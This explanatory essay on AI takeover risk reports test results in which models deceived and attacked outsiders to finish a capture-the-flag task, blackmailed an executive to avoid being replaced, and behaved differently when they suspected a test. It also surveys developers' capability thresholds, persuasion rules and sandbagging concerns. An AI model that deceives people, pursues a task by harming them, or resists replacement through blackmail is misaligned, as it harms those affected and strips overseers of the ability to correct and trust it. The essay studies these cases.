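| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
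| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have zeros in the table, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it couldn't see how to carry the attack out. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 4.8's figure is also probably too low, since it ran out of room to work in about three-quarters of its runs.

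The rate among the Claude models fell from 60% to almost nothing, but the newer models also recognised much more often that they might be in a test, whereas Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or better recognition of tests explains the improvement. AISI seems right to leave the question open, because either explanation would produce the same figures.

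Records of real activity could help settle this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, prompted by incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The search found four such incidents and nothing else as serious, which suggests that such break-ins are rare. But the transcripts came largely from testing and training, and most of them probably gave the model no chance to reach an outsider. The search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed an agent that lied to its own users without going online. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

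### The blackmail experiments of 2025

The best-known earlier evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 models from several companies managed the email of a fictional firm. In one version, the model was told to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it at five o'clock that afternoon. Nobody suggested that it use the affair to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

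Lynch and colleagues had deliberately closed off most other ways of avoiding replacement. Evidence of an affair also turned up in the inbox just when the model could use it as leverage, as it might in a thriller, and a model trained on stories may simply have continued the plot. The figures therefore show that models from several companies would blackmail someone in a situation built to invite it, but they don't measure how often such a situation would come up in an office.

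Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. AISI found the opposite effect with Mythos 5, which used its conclusion that people were simulated as a reason to attack them. The difference may be whether the model expects to be graded on skill, which could make simulated people seem like acceptable targets, or on conduct, which would give it a reason to treat them well.

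Later models have done much better on this test. Anthropic has reported that its Claude models stopped blackmailing anyone in it, starting with Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. By then the scenario was famous, and developers could train against that kind of behaviour. Good results on familiar tests also proved to be poor predictors of results on new ones. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it rated the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's scenarios a few months later, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8.

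### Whose goal was it?

For the argument about AI gaining power, it matters whether an agent deceives people to achieve its assigned goal or a different one. An employee who forges a signature to meet a sales target is taking an assigned goal too far, while one who forges a signature to steal money for their own business has a different goal from the employer's. Both have lied, and the difference may not matter to the customer, but the first employee has no reason to keep forging signatures once the target is met or the manager drops it.

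An agent's goal is assigned if somebody gave it the task, even if it uses methods they would never have allowed. The goal is its own if nobody asked for it and the agent would keep pursuing it after the task ended. Researchers could test for this by cancelling the task halfway through and checking whether the deception stops. They could also give the agent several unrelated tasks and check whether it keeps pursuing the same extra goal, such as collecting passwords that none of the tasks requires.

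By this standard, the agent in the July incident was pursuing an assigned goal. AISI concluded that it acted to complete the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also think this was probably its motive, though they say this is difficult to analyse. The agents' offers to work together concerned the challenge that AISI had set them. None of them tried to break out of the test system or attack AISI's own computers, as an agent with its own goals might have done.

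The incident still supports one step in the argument about power. AISI asked for a flag and never linked that task to deceiving anyone. The agent came up with deception by itself as a way to get the flag, which is how instrumental goals are supposed to arise. A simple calculation shows why an agent might do this. Suppose finding the flag is worth 100 points, every honest method has failed, and lying to a stranger has a 3% chance of success. Lying is then worth 3 points on average. An agent that counts the harm to the stranger as a loss of 10 points won't lie, but one that ignores the harm will. Training is meant to make the agent count the harm. But if the agent can persuade itself that the stranger doesn't exist, the loss drops to zero, however well it was trained to care about real people.

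The blackmail experiments come closer to showing that a model has a goal of its own. In a version that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4, the model learned that its replacement would share its values and be more capable. Opus 4 hadn't been told to preserve itself, and if it had cared only about its assigned work, it should have welcomed the change. Instead, it resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs. Perhaps it doubted what it had read about its successor, or was acting out the part of a threatened machine.

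There is also a case between the two. AISI told Mythos 5 to find the flag, but nobody told it to finish tasks by any means necessary. If it has that tendency, it got it from training and brings it to every task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them complete the task. They had no access to the details of Anthropic's training, so this is a guess, but a plausible one. Such a model would be dangerous to anyone who got in the way of its task, even though it would have no ambitions of its own.

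The remedies also differ. Clearer instructions removed most of Astra's attacks, and stopping the test ended those of Mythos 5. Neither remedy would be as reliable with an agent that had its own goal, since it would have a reason to hide the goal and avoid being stopped. But stopping a task helps only if somebody is willing to stop it. A security exercise ends when the agent finds the flag, whereas an agent told to increase a company's revenue never finishes, so lying can remain useful to it for as long as the company keeps it running.

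## What developers and governments do about the possibility

If an AI gained lasting control through invention or manipulation, it would be too late to learn from the accident and write a rule against it. Developers who take such scenarios seriously therefore have to identify abilities that could do irreversible harm, test new models for them, and decide in advance what level of ability requires safeguards.

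OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to choose which abilities it covers. The harm an ability could cause must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the "High" level for an ability needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

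Models improve between tests, so the warning threshold has to be well below the dangerous level of ability. If a company tests every six months, and the ability grows as fast as AI's recent progress on software tasks, the threshold has to be around 30% of the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose. The company may move them or test more often if progress makes the safety margin too small.

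### Why persuasion is harder to test than hacking

A hacking test has a clear result because the AI either gets into the computer or it doesn't. Testers can also use copies of the software that banks and power stations run, so success in the test means much the same as success outside it. One way for an AI to reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. This standard is demanding, but testers can check whether an AI meets it. OpenAI has since announced that it couldn't rule out having reached that level.

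Tests of persuasion have no such pass mark. An AI that moves strangers 14 points on a 100-point scale may or may not be able to get a finance director to transfer money. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm in an experiment, so they look for small changes and treat them as a sign of larger ones. They also doubt tests that use simulated people, since manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind. Their results differed between topics and countries, so a safe result for health advice in Britain wouldn't show that the same AI is safe on investments in India.

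The danger also depends on the people the model deals with and how their decisions are checked. A model that could ruin a bank where a single trusting manager approves payments might be harmless at one where two people check every payment.

### The rules on manipulation

Of the three leading American developers, only Google DeepMind has a capability level for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" enough that it would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects to revise it. It recommends only moderate security for such a model, on the grounds that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. This reasoning fits the 2026 midterms better than the Arup fraud, which took only one video call.

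Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached this level, although the model changed what people believed and did in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. Both findings can be true because the level requires severe harm, which no ethical experiment can demonstrate. Google's staff therefore have to judge how much harm a small effect in a survey could lead to in the real world. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on such internal judgement with little external accountability.

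The level is also limited to people who misuse a model to manipulate others. For an AI that acts on its own, Google DeepMind has a separate level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches that level when the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

OpenAI did the opposite and removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy. The Critical level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The main reasons OpenAI gave for the removal were that many of the problems need solutions across society and that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company relies instead on its published rules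 for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described it as downgrading a key risk.

OpenAI didn't specify which criteria persuasion failed. The most likely are the requirements that the harm be measurable and that it be immediate or irreparable. Ruling out persuasion on these grounds is reasonable for elections, since voters who regret their choice can usually vote again. It is less reasonable when an AI talks a guard into releasing it, because that mistake might be permanent.

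Limits on customers also don't stop an agent from manipulating people on its own initiative, as Mythos 5 did. OpenAI partly covers this elsewhere by studying models' tendency to undermine safeguards through deception and their "long-range autonomy", which includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". But these research topics have no High or Critical levels of their own, and they lead to extra safeguards mainly when a model has already reached one of those levels for something else.

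Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, and none is for persuasion. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AIs with access to sensitive systems, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic does suggest that, to show a widely trusted AI won't commit sabotage, a developer might need evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive or manipulate its users. Such evidence is more relevant to the argument about power than a persuasion score would be, but it is harder to establish because tests before release can miss the tendency, as they did with Mythos 5.

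Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues note, only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They argue that manipulation also wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, even if no harm results. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can observe a model's tactics before release but not the eventual harm.

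The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must assess, along with weapons, hacking and loss of control. It describes the risk as AI that helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The code sets no numerical risk level, so each company defines its own. OpenAI dropped this risk from its own framework but agreed to assess it in Europe by signing the code.

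The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework in 2025 that sets a yellow line for each risk as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. In the laboratory's first tests that year, most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none crossed any red line.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated these tests. It defines the risk as causing "significant opinion shifts" in people or other models through dialogue, especially by unfair means. This time ten newer models tried to persuade other AIs, and those that reason step by step did much better than earlier generations. Extra training made AIs harder to persuade, reducing the shifts in opinion by up to 62%, but it did not protect people. Tests between AIs cost little and are useful where one AI supervises another, but they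 are weak evidence about humans for the reason Akbulut and colleagues give.

### The rules on invention

Nobody can test whether an AI would invent a technology that no one has thought of. The closest thing to a general rule is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself as examples. For now the company tests only for AI research, where it expects AI to be strongest and finds progress easiest to measure. It also expects that faster AI research could bring on the other dangers very quickly.

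All three companies have levels for this ability.

| Developer and level | What AI has to do | What the company plans or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
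| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Replace any of its teams that improve AI, at about the same cost | Exceptional security, across the whole industry |
| Anthropic | Replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, close monitoring and published risk reports |

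OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher than Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's example of Critical is producing a new generation of models in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A company working at twice the 2024 pace could meet Anthropic's threshold, but it would still need about ten weeks.

Doubling the pace of progress is also harder than it sounds. Anthropic imagines a normal year in which computing grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in total. Making two years of such progress in one would require an 81-fold gain. If computing still grew only threefold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient. They would be improving at three times their usual pace, as in Cotra's estimate.

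Anthropic's level for novel weapons applies to an AI that could do the work of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new chemical or biological weapon as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's Critical level covers an AI that helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and also one that creates such a threat with laboratory equipment and without human help. Only that last case resembles Sable, which designed its own virus. In the others a person wants the weapon, so those cases don't involve the second part of the claim, about an AI's own goals.

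### Anthropic meets its own threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its research threshold, as then defined, was "becoming increasingly difficult". In August it published an estimate that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

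On 10 November, five days after METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

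It makes sense to count expectations because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will act late. A week earlier, Anthropic had told investors that in the past it had noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic didn't specify which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR had to leave the company's forecasts out of its public assessment.

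Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Semafor reported that the company had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, partly because competitors wouldn't pause. It now plans to keep records of all critical AI development, have AI search them for threats from staff and from AIs, and let outsiders review its risk reports. The penalty for missing the goals in its safety plan is weak for a company racing several others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that missing them would, in the company's words, "reflect poorly" on it.

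Persuasion also matters to the monitoring plan. Anthropic warns that AIs at this level may do much of the research on their own safety and be good at manipulating evidence, so developers should be suspicious of that evidence. Such an AI would need to mislead only the few people who decide whether it is safe.

### Stop, test or prepare

Yudkowsky and Soares think no set of thresholds is good enough. A threshold works only if developers can recognise a dangerous AI and still control it, and they expect developers to get only one real test of that control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for an international treaty that bans the development of more powerful AI and monitors large collections of AI chips, with military force as a last resort against countries that refuse.

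They accept all three parts of the claim, but someone could support a ban with much less confidence. Such a person might think it 80% likely that general AI will gain these abilities, 40% likely that it would then use them for its own goals, and 30% likely that this would be enough to overpower people. Together these give a probability of about 10%, which many people would consider far too high for an outcome nobody could reverse.

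Developers who rely on capability thresholds need to accept only that an AI may learn to invent technologies and manipulate people. Most of the thresholds also guard against human misuse, so they are useful even if AIs never have goals of their own. But the approach assumes that abilities grow gradually enough for tests to catch them, and that models don't hide what they can do. OpenAI acknowledges that models may hide their abilities by listing deliberate underperformance in tests as a research topic.

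Competition also weakens thresholds. Google DeepMind counts a release as less risky if rivals already offer similar models with few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, though it promises to announce the change and to stay safer than the competitor. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry than those in its own plans, but won't commit to following them alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

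That is a real problem, but it also gives every company a reason to continue. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing to mean that it will not slow down alone and that its business plan depends on AI that builds better AI.

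Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into making society harder to harm. This suits persuasion especially well because, in their example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a shop or a swindler. They would therefore rather improve the filters and checks at the receiving end. They also favour whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and more research on defences. They accept that AI may become very capable, but reject the third part of the claim as long as people keep control of institutions.

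Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers, because one failure would then affect everyone and those developers would hold too much power. This is their biggest difference from Yudkowsky and Soares, who favor a worldwide ban. One argument for a ban is that governments could lift it if it proved unnecessary, but nobody could undo an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the powers needed to enforce the ban might also be hard to take back. Better email filters and requiring second signatures are worthwhile on either view, though they wouldn't be enough against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

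The two sides come closest to agreeing about AI that builds its own successors, since Narayanan wants regulators to target it. OpenAI promises to halt development if its AI reaches the company's Critical level before adequate safeguards are in place. Anthropic has reached a lower threshold and is still developing new models.
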